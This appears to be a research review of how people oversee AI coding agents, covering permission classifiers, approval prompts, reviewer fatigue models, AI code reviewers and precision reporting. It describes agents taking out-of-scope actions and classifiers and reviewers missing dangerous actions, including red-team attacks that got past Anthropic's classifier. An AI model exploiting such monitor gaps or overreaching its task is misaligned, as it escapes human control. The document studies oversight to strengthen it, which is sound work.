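After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did, and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants in the rules group later than the rest, but excluding them gave a similar result.

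The rules did badly because most of them (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Choosing "never" for private information would have worked well, because none of the user's tasks required the assistant to read it. Only 10 of 35 participants did so. If all of them had, and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the group with model review. But participants had to set their rules before they knew what the day would involve, and a ban on spending money would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride they wanted.

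Receiving fewer prompts did not seem to make people in the model-review group pay more attention, though this was a small test. The model had removed eight harmless requests and forwarded all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching requests, compared with 40% among people who answered every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

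Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so people who write rules may believe they have set limits when the rules only mean they will be asked later.

### Prompts that show consequences

If people must answer prompts, the prompts can at least contain the facts they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the person knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct, but the file contains the full invoices.

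The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, 960 in total. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
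| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt quoted the user's restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the file came from the full invoices. It left the person to decide whether sending the file was acceptable.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could easily be chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence prompt.

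Better prompts take more time and lead people to reject more legitimate requests. If these rates still held when only 1 request in 1,000 was unsafe, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would cause nearly 200 extra rejections of legitimate requests for each unsafe approval it prevented. People would probably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe, if unsafe ones were that rare.

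The time each prompt takes matters less if something else has already removed most of the prompts. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests that left OpenAI's sandbox would take over six and a half hours to answer, while the three that remained after Auto-review would take less than two minutes.

The consequence prompt also gives people something new to trust, the summary. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, but the monitor that would produce them in practice detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. People who rely on the summary might stop looking for the violations it omits.

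### Choosing when to ask

An agent could learn which actions a particular developer wants to see. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. The paper's prototype, also called Hedwig, records what a developer approves, rejects and corrects. It then scores each proposed action using features such as the size of the change, how sensitive the code is and how often the developer has rejected similar work. Depending on the score, Hedwig approves the action silently, approves it but lists it in a summary, or asks the developer.

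The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 operations, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Another model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the operations. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, given the cautious developer's preferences in its instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

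No real developers took part in the test, and real approval histories might be misleading. Hedwig treats approvals as evidence that the developer trusts a kind of action, so if the developer has been approving prompts without reading them, it may ask less often about actions that nobody has checked. Hedwig also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help, but the test didn't examine this.

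People can also control an agent's work by reviewing its plan before it starts. Waypoint, built by Felder and colleagues, turns an agent's plan into a structured document that lists its assumptions, decisions and tests. The developer can comment on any part before authorising the work. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

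Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time agents spent on revisions. Developers made 83 separate requests or comments with Waypoint, compared with 54 in ordinary plan mode. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7.

Agents then carried out all the plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added through Waypoint, but only 11 of the 18 from ordinary plans. But every version passed the researchers' tests of the required features, so the extra review didn't improve the results of those tests.

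Developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent work alone. But they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a gain in understanding. If there was no gain, some of the added confidence was unjustified. The study also didn't test whether reviewing a plan prevents dangerous actions, and approving a plan can't stop an agent from doing something that isn't in it.

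*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as an agent asks for more approvals. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

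Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a guard had scored for risk. The guard lets the lowest-risk actions run and sends the rest to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

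In this model, oversight works best when the reviewer sees only some of the actions. When the guard leaves out harmless actions, the reviewer has more attention for dangerous ones, but this stops helping once the guard also leaves out too many dangerous ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measured it, so the result shows what would follow if people tired in this way. Real reviewers may behave differently. Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which is below the minimum in Turan's model for an exhausted reviewer. In the chemical-plant experiments, by contrast, people who had time to check alarms kept checking them even when 90% were false.

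The best shares in the table also depend on the unusual mix of actions. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 (66%) as needing approval or blocking. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewing 64% of them would waste nearly all of the reviewer's attention, and the best share would probably be much lower.

### Where a person should still decide

Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to reviewing each comment before an agent posts it on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these customers for its own publicity, so their accounts show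 how some people divide reviewing between themselves and auto mode, but not how well it turns out.

The classifier's misses are mostly mistakes about what the user agreed to, which the user knows directly. How much this helps depends on whether the user reads the request. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and a careful person catches 80% of those, only 3.4% get through both. If the person rejects only about 5% of the misses, as Anthropic's testers did, about 16% get through.

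People can realistically read such requests carefully if they are rare and look different from routine ones. Suppose five of the 720 actions that left OpenAI's sandbox had affected a live system. A developer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes. Each prompt could list what the action would delete or change. For the branches, the prompt would list every branch, its owner and the date of its last change, next to the user's original words.

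Some actions are too dangerous to approve with a single click. Anthropic's classifier calls these "hard denies", and they include sending private code or passwords to an outside service. An organisation can add its own rules to the category. The user can't approve a hard deny in auto mode, and has to leave that mode or run the command personally. Blocking actions this way makes a reflexive approval much less likely, but it can cause harm when the action is urgent. In the hospital trial, a nearly unavoidable block delayed treatment for four patients. A company that blocks all agent changes to its live systems therefore needs a quick way for an authorised person to make changes during an outage.

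## Can AI reviewers and AI filters make warnings worth reading?

Developers often ignore warnings because so many are useless, and language models could reduce the number in two ways. An AI filter reads each warning from a static analyzer and discards those it judges false. An AI reviewer reads the code and writes its own comments, ideally fewer and more relevant than an analyzer's. Either way, developers don't see what the AI wrongly left out.

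### Discarding false alarms

Du and colleagues tried several filters on 433 alarms from Tencent, 328 of which reviewers had judged false. In the best filter, static analysis identified the conditions under which the program would reach the reported error, and a language model judged whether they could all be true at once. This filter removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. The AI filters took an average of two seconds to two minutes per alarm and cost at most 12 cents, whereas an employee needed at least ten minutes.

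The study describes the best filter's recall as high, but losing even a few real bugs could matter. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes of staff time, removing 94% of them saves about 100 hours. If the filter also discarded 10% of the 105 real bugs, it would save about ten hours for each bug it hid. That would be worthwhile only if a hidden bug did less harm, on average, than losing ten hours of staff time.

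*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on warnings from the analyzer CodeQL. Each warning came with advice about that type of weakness and the route that untrusted data took through the program. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. On warnings from seven real projects, GPT-5 scored 0.955. Its recall was 91.4%, so it discarded about one real vulnerability in twelve. Together, the two scores imply that nearly every warning it kept was real.

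Other models did much worse on real code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on a standard set of test programs but only 0.372 on the real projects, so a team that relied on the test-program score could have picked a filter that works poorly on real code.

### Why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one

One run of the program that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing a warning requires showing that no possible run would trigger the bug. A language model can give a convincing reason for dismissing a warning without showing this.

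*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The code takes a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it to limit how far it writes into a 16-entry list. The check appears sufficient but isn't, because the program then copies the user's 64-bit number into a 32-bit variable. The negative number −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 when copied, so the program writes past the end of the list.

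An earlier AI filter and a manual review had both missed this bug. The Tencent study treats reviewers' verdicts as the truth, so under its method, if a filter dismissed a warning about such a bug, that would count as correctly removing a false alarm.

Li and colleagues built a system called Evident, in which a language model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs. A precise static analyzer then examines every value the harness's variables could take, which would be too slow to do for the whole driver. Evident discards the warning only if the analyzer proves that the error can't happen in the harness, so the language model never decides whether a warning is false.

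The model could still undermine the proof, for example by writing a harness in which the user's number always lies between 0 and 16. Evident therefore requires such inputs to cover every value their type allows. It also checks that the harness includes the steps that the original warning says lead the data to the error. If the system can't settle the question, it keeps the warning.

The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. The table compares it with filters that let the model decide, all using GPT-5.5. Some of the figures for those filters are calculated from their reported accuracy.

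| | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | Share of remaining warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Model decides | 117–131 | 11–18 | 38–45% |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 41% |

With the other three models, Evident removed as few as 78 false alarms (48.8%, compared with 63.8% with GPT-5.5), but it never discarded a confirmed bug. The filters that let the model decide discarded some bugs with every model.

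The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than Evident, even though they lost 27.5% to 45% of the bugs. False alarms outnumbered bugs by four to one, so removing more of them more than offset the effect of the lost bugs on accuracy.

Evident missed none of the 40 bugs, but with so few bugs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Its checks catch only common mistakes in a harness and don't prove that the harness preserves every way of triggering the error. People also still have to read at least 58 false alarms to find the 40 bugs, though that is far fewer than 160.

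### When an AI relies on another checker

A static analyzer can also mislead an AI that uses its results as evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable. Each function came in two versions, from before and after developers fixed a real security fault. The models also received notes from a static analyzer, some of which the researchers had falsified.

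A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function already had the check it was missing, and cited a line number. A false alarm claimed that a fixed function lacked a check it needed. The model could disprove either by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes differed. The table shows how often one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, judged the function correctly.

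| | True notes | False notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable function, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed function, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

The false alarms improved the model's accuracy because they led it to examine a particular operation, where it usually found the check that the note described as missing. The model disputed the note in 80% of its answers about false alarms, but in only 28% of those about false assurances.

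False assurances significantly reduced detection of vulnerable functions in five of the eleven models tested, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any model. But accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the notes, because a model that calls almost everything vulnerable will do so regardless of their content.

Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances made "safe" verdicts 11 points more common on average, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts 6 points less common. The difference between the two effects was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

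This is over-reliance in the behavioural sense, whether or not a language model has anything like human trust. In Meyer's terms, the models relied too readily on the tool's all-clear but did not comply blindly with its alarms. They could often find the error. When asked to check each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims didn't reliably help. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could be chance. It worked better to check the notes in a separate step and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised accuracy from 54% to 66%, though a second model's gain was only half as large and could be chance.

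Using the checking step to filter warnings would be risky because it also rejected 45% of the analyzer's true concerns. Not all of those concerns pointed to a vulnerability, but the result shows that a model can examine alarms closely and still dismiss too many of them.

The researchers invented the false notes, and real analyzers make different mistakes. They also showed the models each function in isolation. Still, the results suggest that an AI reviewer does not provide an independent second opinion once it has read an analyzer's all-clear.

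### AI reviewers in daily use

Companies have begun using AI reviewers because agents write code faster than people can check it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI favoured precision over recall to keep developers' trust, according to *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), ZenML's summary of OpenAI's account. As with permission classifiers, catching more problems may not help if the extra false alarms lead people to skip more comments. The reviewer handles more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

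The rate of 52.7% is well above the 9% that Ljungberg and colleagues estimated for an earlier set of analyzers, but below the fix rate of over 70% that Facebook reported for Infer. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive. Developers may like a comment without acting on it, and those who react may not be typical. Trębacz also identified over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

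OpenHands, which makes coding agents, reports in *The Verification Stack* (2026) that its average time to merge a change fell by 58% after it introduced an AI reviewer. Changes might merge faster because the AI finds problems early, or because people review them less. To assess quality, OpenHands had a language model list the suggestions from the AI and from people and determine which ones reached the merged code. This compares the two but leaves out any bug that both missed.

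*How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) describes a more elaborate system at Anthropic. Several agents look for bugs in each change, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and findings that pass the vote block the change until somebody resolves them. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people need to approve the change. The team aims to have at most one person involved in most changes, without an increase in reverts (changes that it has to undo) or incidents.

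Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI reviewer caused the improvement, since the coding models and other safeguards may have improved too. The total number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have had 20% more reverts. The revert count also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet and faults that the team fixed with a new change.

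Even a capable AI reviewer can create extra work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's changes went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### How many wrong comments will Linux developers accept?

Linux kernel developers have publicly debated how much noise to tolerate from an AI reviewer. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an AI reviewer that examines every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list, with Google paying for the computing. It estimated from limited manual checks that Sashiko's false positive rate was well within 20%, and that most of the false positives were debatable.

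Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches to accept, wanted authors to resolve or convincingly refute every question in Sashiko's reviews before he applied their patches (Morton, 2026). He searched his emails and found 22 replies in which authors agreed their patches needed changes and two in which they disagreed. Another 10 to 15 authors had not yet replied.

Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who reviews patches in the same area, objected that this counted a review as a success if even one of its comments was right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid. Both could be right, because if a review contains two comments and each has an independent 50% chance of being right, there is a 75% chance that at least one is.

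Stoakes mainly objected to making people answer every comment. Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can judge them, and running the tool again often produces new ones. A newcomer might also keep rewriting a patch to satisfy mistaken comments. Pedro Falcato found it strange to require an AI's approval when the rules did not require review by the human maintainers.

Even correct comments can burden the wrong person. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews. About 9% concerned bugs that were already in the surrounding code, which left patch submitters to deal with somebody else's bug. These findings appeared in only 19% of the reviews, but took up an average of 28% of the text in those reviews. The analysis did not measure whether the findings were correct.

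pbonzini (2026), a kernel developer, pointed out that human reviewers also raise concerns that turn out to be wrong, "we just call them questions instead", and that answering Sashiko takes about as much effort as answering them. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false positive helps nobody. But a graphics developer told Morton that Sashiko was right about half the time on graphics code, and that even its mistakes usually helped people question their assumptions.

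Morton responded that he would accept "a lot less than 50%" because keeping bugs out of Linux is so important. At 50%, people examine two comments for each real problem, which is worth the effort if the problem would have crashed many computers. But this work falls on reviewers who already have too much to do, and if they start skimming the comments, the tool's recall matters less.

Sashiko now sends its reviews to a group's mailing list only if that group opts in. Sean Christopherson (2026) wanted the reviews for part of the kernel's virtualisation code because Sashiko had found so many bugs that would have been painful to debug later. A proposed guideline for another part of the kernel encourages but does not require authors to check the reviews. In *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, Ferreira (2026) reports that Torvalds, the creator of Linux,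 called AI a useful tool and rejected the idea that Linux is an anti-AI project.

### The bugs that a quiet checker hides

The developers who complain about Sashiko can at least see its mistakes. People have fewer reasons to ignore a checker that comments less often, but they also see little sign of what it misses.

In October 2026, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, looked up the results of GitHub's ReviewBench, a benchmark for AI reviewers. The top entry, a version of GitHub's own Copilot reviewer, had a precision of 87.8% but found only 26% of the known issues. At those rates, developers on a project with 100 known issues would see about 30 comments, four of them wrong, and the reviewer would miss the other 74 issues.

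Those developers would have good reason to trust the comments, but they might also start to assume that code with no review comments has no problems. Foma cites a team lead at the software company Linear who no longer reads diffs line by line because agents now "mostly" find the bugs. If a person would find half of all issues alone and an AI reviewer finds 26% first, the person still has to find about a third of the rest, or more issues will be missed than without the AI.

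AI filters have the same problem. In the Android test, about 41% of the warnings that Evident kept were real, compared with 38% to 45% for the filters that let GPT-5.5 decide. Somebody who read only the remaining warnings would have found the filters about equally good, and would not have known that some of them had discarded 11 or more real bugs. Reading more of the remaining warnings would not correct this impression. A discarded bug might eventually cause a failure, but people may not connect that failure with the filter.

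One remedy is to have people inspect a random sample of the discarded warnings. In the Android test, 8% to 13% of the warnings discarded by the filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were real bugs. A sample of 30 would include at least one real bug more than 90% of the time, and inspecting it would take five hours at ten minutes per warning.

Teams need larger samples when real bugs are rarer among the discarded warnings. If the Tencent filter discarded 10% of the real bugs, they would make up only about 3% of the discarded warnings, because the filter removed so many false alarms. A sample of 30 would include at least one real bug only about 63% of the time, and a team would need to inspect about 70 warnings for a 90% chance of finding one.

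The people who inspect the sample also have to recognise a bug, and those who manually reviewed the audio driver missed one. Inspectors may look less carefully if they know an AI has already dismissed the warnings. A team could reduce this risk by mixing discarded and kept warnings without marking which are which.

Sampling is harder for AI reviewers, because a bug that the AI never noticed leaves no discarded warning to inspect. At Anthropic, people could sample the findings that the agents voted down, but this would reveal only bugs that at least one agent had noticed. To estimate the rest, a team could fully review a random sample of the changes that received no comments, or insert known bugs and count how many the AI finds. Such a review takes much longer than inspecting a warning, because the person doesn't know where to look. Inserted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

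## How should a checker's precision be reported?

Published figures should let readers work out how many of a checker's alarms will be false and how many harmful actions will get through, but they often leave out something needed to do this. Accuracy alone can mislead because harmful actions may be rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a company could truthfully advertise Anthropic's permission classifier as "99.6% accurate", though a checker that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

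### Out of how many?

An error rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives counts from Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous tasks. Some of the counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| | All 253 actions | The 160 actions the classifier examined |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81%) | 64 of 91 (70%) |
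| Permitted actions blocked | 22 of 111 (20%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Anyone deciding whether to use auto mode needs the figures for all actions, because an edit that skips the classifier can do as much harm as a command the classifier approves. To improve the classifier, developers need the figures for the actions it examined. A company that quoted the lower miss rate (70%) and the lower false-positive rate (20%) would be combining numbers from the two sets.

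Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but the denominator is unclear. Anthropic describes the test set as 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, but doesn't say whether these included file reads, which never reach the classifier in normal use. If half of them were file reads and the classifier flagged none of those, the rate for the actions it normally checks would be 0.8%.

Users experience whole sessions, so a report should also give a per-session figure. If the false-positive rate is F and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly blocking at least one of n harmless checked actions is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. For n = 200, the chance is the 55% mentioned earlier if F is 0.4%, and 80% if F is 0.8%.

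However, retries probably make false alarms cluster. If false alarms always came in pairs, only 33% of these sessions would have any, but the average would still be 0.8 per session. The average is therefore the safer figure to publish.

Reporting the share of sessions with a block can also make a checker look more useful than it is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if the classifier checked about 26 harmless actions per session. The share of blocks that were correct would be better evidence.

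### How common was the danger?

A checker's precision should be reported with the base rate of the test. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 27 of the classifier's 49 blocks were right, a precision of 55%. This is far higher than the 17% calculated earlier for ordinary work, but 57% of the actions the classifier examined were out of scope, so blocking actions at random would have been slightly more precise.

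Usually nobody knows the base rate in real use, so a report should give precision at several plausible ones.

### How many cases?

Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, or about nine of 52 dangerous actions, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the checker would miss between 9 and 30 dangerous actions in every 100,000 actions. Precision would stay between 15% and 19% across that range because it depends mostly on the false alarms. Reporting only precision would therefore hide most of the uncertainty about misses.

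Anthropic would need about 220 dangerous actions to narrow the interval to ±5 percentage points. Real cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice it.

The fast filter's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The published rates may be averages over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't say so. Even if they are, the interval would still be wide, because repeating the test on the same 52 actions shows how much the classifier's verdicts vary, but not how it would do on a different 52.

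A result of zero needs an interval too. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for AI agents that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, 15 times Anthropic's rate.

### Which check, and which harm?

In its strictest setting, the Parallax system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%). One classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, a language model caused the other four, and the system's fixed rules caused none. The classifier was trained to recognise hostile text, and it classified ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks with complete confidence. Somebody who saw only the 36% might reject the whole system, although most of the false alarms came from using one classifier on the wrong kind of input.

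A pooled figure can also hide misses. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions and 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks. Combining the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, because the invented cases outnumber the real ones by nearly 20 to 1.

Reports should also break down misses by severity. Turan assigned a penalty of 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should never run. Two checkers with ten misses each could therefore have total penalties of 50 and 500. Another team might choose different penalties, but it can apply them only if the report gives a separate count of severe misses.

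### Correct, or acted upon?

Anyone reporting a checker's precision should specify whether it measures the share of alarms that were correct or the share that somebody acted on. The two can differ greatly, as they did for Infer's nightly reports at Facebook.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* explains why the company makes no claims about its analyzers' rates of true positives and false negatives. Nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered, and judging every report would take too long when the code is always changing. Facebook instead looks at the action rate and at missed bugs that come to light in other ways, such as crashes or reports from outsiders.

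A team can estimate its checker's false-alarm rate by judging a random sample of reports, so the difficulty of judging every report is a weak reason to give no figure. If 20% of 400 sampled reports were false, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Missed bugs are harder to count because some remain unknown. Facebook's count of known misses is a reasonable substitute for the total if readers understand that it is a minimum.

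### Where did the cases and labels come from?

Flawed test data can make a poor checker look very good. Several research teams had reported excellent results from filters trained to predict which FindBugs warnings developers would act on. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, reproduced an average F1 score of 0.88 across nine projects, then found two faults in the tests.

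One fault was data leakage, meaning the filter had information it could not have in real use. For example, it used the share of warnings in the same file that developers had dealt with. The software calculated this share from the code as it stood two years later, and included the warning that the filter had to judge. The other fault was that many warnings appeared in both the training and test data. A rule that copied the label of a matching training warning scored 0.75.

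After Kang and colleagues removed the leaked information and the duplicates, the filter's average F1 fell to 0.31, which was lower than the score of a rule that flagged every warning.

The labels were doubtful too. The earlier studies counted a warning as worth acting on if it had disappeared from the code two years later. Waiting four years raised the average share of warnings counted this way from 40% to 54%, and in one project from 10% to 66%. When Kang and colleagues inspected 1,357 warnings that had disappeared, they judged only 49% worth acting on. Another 13% were false alarms. They couldn't classify the remaining 38%, often because somebody had changed the code for another reason.

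Developers of a checker can reduce the risk of leakage by testing it on cases they have never seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and kept a separate set for a retest. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so it may be too favourable. On the unseen attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

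Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier's miss rate varies more than tenfold depending on where the cases come from, although some of that variation may come from changes to the classifier between tests.

| Source of the dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 52 | 17% |
| Invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
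| Commands planted in the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the improvements | not stated | 7% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions the classifier examined | 91 | 70% |

Automatic labels add their own errors. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared an automatic judge of out-of-scope behaviour with human labels on 50 samples. The judge flagged every sample that people considered out of scope, but people disagreed with 24% of its flags. If the same were true of a whole benchmark, a reported out-of-scope rate of 20% would be about 15% by human labels.

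### How far do people agree about what is risky?

Even careful people often disagree about whether an agent should have asked first. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged 156 actions, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. For each action, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three students agreed on 79 actions, two of the three agreed on 70, and each chose a different answer on the remaining seven.

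Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.54 for whether the agent should simply act, and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses.

A model's score could depend heavily on who supplied the labels. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the labels varied by up to 25 percentage points depending on which student's labels Pochampally used. But the ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so one set of labels may be enough to compare checkers even if it can't establish how accurate any of them is.

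A very crude rule can also get a good agreement score. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a rule that mostly looked for risky words. It agreed with the students' majority on 69.1% of actions, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But when one important detail changed, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 cases (19%). The models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of cases. Testing a checker on pairs of actions that differ in one important detail can reveal that it is reacting to the wrong thing.

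People may agree even less about when to interrupt a coding agent. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the same instructions and a record of 56 actions by an agent fixing a bug. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with no action flagged by all three and an alpha of 0.05. One annotator had first flagged 53 of the 56 and had to start again with clearer instructions. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so this single run may not have contained an obvious moment to step in.

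Other studies report much higher agreement. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two raters agreed on 210 of 216 records of agents using computers. They applied safety criteria written for each case, which left less room for personal tolerance of risk. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), raters gave tool calls exactly the same risk score 91.5% of the time. Such percentages are hard to interpret without correcting for chance agreement. If two raters each flagged a random 5% of actions, they would still agree on 90.5% of all actions (0.95² + 0.05²).

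Some disagreement reflects differences in what people want. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected all requests to delete files, and some participants would not let an agent run Git operations on its own. For those participants, a checker that allows a routine push has missed something, while most developers would consider blocking the push a false alarm.

Removing disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped samples in which the user's request was unclear or several labels were defensible. Keeping only the actions on which all three students agreed would have removed nearly half of Pochampally's benchmark. A report should state how many cases the raters disputed and give the checker's error rates with and without them.

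### Does telling people the figures help?

Reporting the right figures might not change how people use a checker. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested this with 60 participants, who steered a simulated swarm of drones while an automated detector looked for threats in photographs. Each participant used two detectors, one that was right in 74% of trials and one that was right in 90%. A third of the participants knew the detectors' overall accuracy, a third knew their predictive values, and the rest knew the share of threats each detector caught and the share of safe cases it passed.

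The table shows how often participants relied on the detector's silence without looking at the photographs, and their average score per trial out of 15.

| Information | Reliance: weaker detector | Reliance: better detector | Score: weaker detector | Score: better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Shares of threats caught and safe cases passed | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

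People who knew the predictive values relied the most on the absence of an alarm. Both they and the people who knew the overall accuracy scored significantly higher than the third group, mainly because they steered better. The information had no significant effect on how often people followed alarms without checking or on how many threats they detected.

Predictive values are easier to use because they show how likely an alarm or a silence is to be right. To work that out from the share of threats caught, participants also needed the base rate, which the researchers didn't give them. Including it might have narrowed the gap.

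Threats were common in this experiment, appearing in 30% of trials. Du, Huang and Yang expected predictive values to help even more when threats are rare, because people could safely rely on the absence of an alarm more often. That may be true when a miss does little harm, but a coding agent's rare mistakes can do serious damage. A developer who sees a negative predictive value of 99.98% might stop reading commands that still deserve attention.

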